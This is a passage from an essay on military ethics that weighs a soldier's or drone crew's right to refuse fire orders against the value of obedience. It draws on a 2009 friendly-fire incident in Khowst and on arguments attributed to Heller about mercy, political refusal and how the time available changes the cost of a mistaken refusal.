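Extra information does not guarantee that a commander is right. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers during a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men wounded two other Rangers. He had every source of information that the argument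 for deferring to commanders relies on. Giving his gunners a veto would not have helped either, because they believed the same thing he did. Ramos thinks that software that pointed out contradictions in the reports might have helped.

Obedience also protects civilians when the crew is more aggressive than its commander. The British crew who begged to fire on a sniper team held back because their commander would not clear them. Troops who are used to deciding for themselves when not to shoot may start deciding for themselves when to shoot, and an air force cannot easily train the first habit without encouraging the second. This is the best reason to worry about Heller's cruel soldier, even if the formal right covers only refusal.

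Heller adds that mercy is harmless to an army only while it remains rare. If enough soldiers decline to kill the enemy, their side loses, which would be welcome if it were the aggressor but disastrous if it had been invaded. The political argument has the same problem, because soldiers whose possible refusal deters a would-be dictator can also refuse an elected government's order to defend a minority they dislike. A duty to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders is meant to give the protection without the risk. It works fairly well for orders that anyone would recognise as criminal, but it does not help in the case of the man and the bicycle.

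In that kind of case, the time available matters more than the formal right to refuse. A refusal is most likely to prevent a strike when the target is about to disappear, but a mistaken refusal is often most harmful then too. If the target is a car bomb approaching a checkpoint, for example, people at the checkpoint may die. Any rule that gives the operator an effective veto over such strikes has to accept some of those deaths. When the target will be in the same house all week, a mistaken refusal delays the strike by a day, so the troops lose little. But a correct refusal also achieves little if the next crew doesn't know about it. A commander who had to pass the objection to the relief crew and to the general who approved the target would lose some time but could still order the strike.
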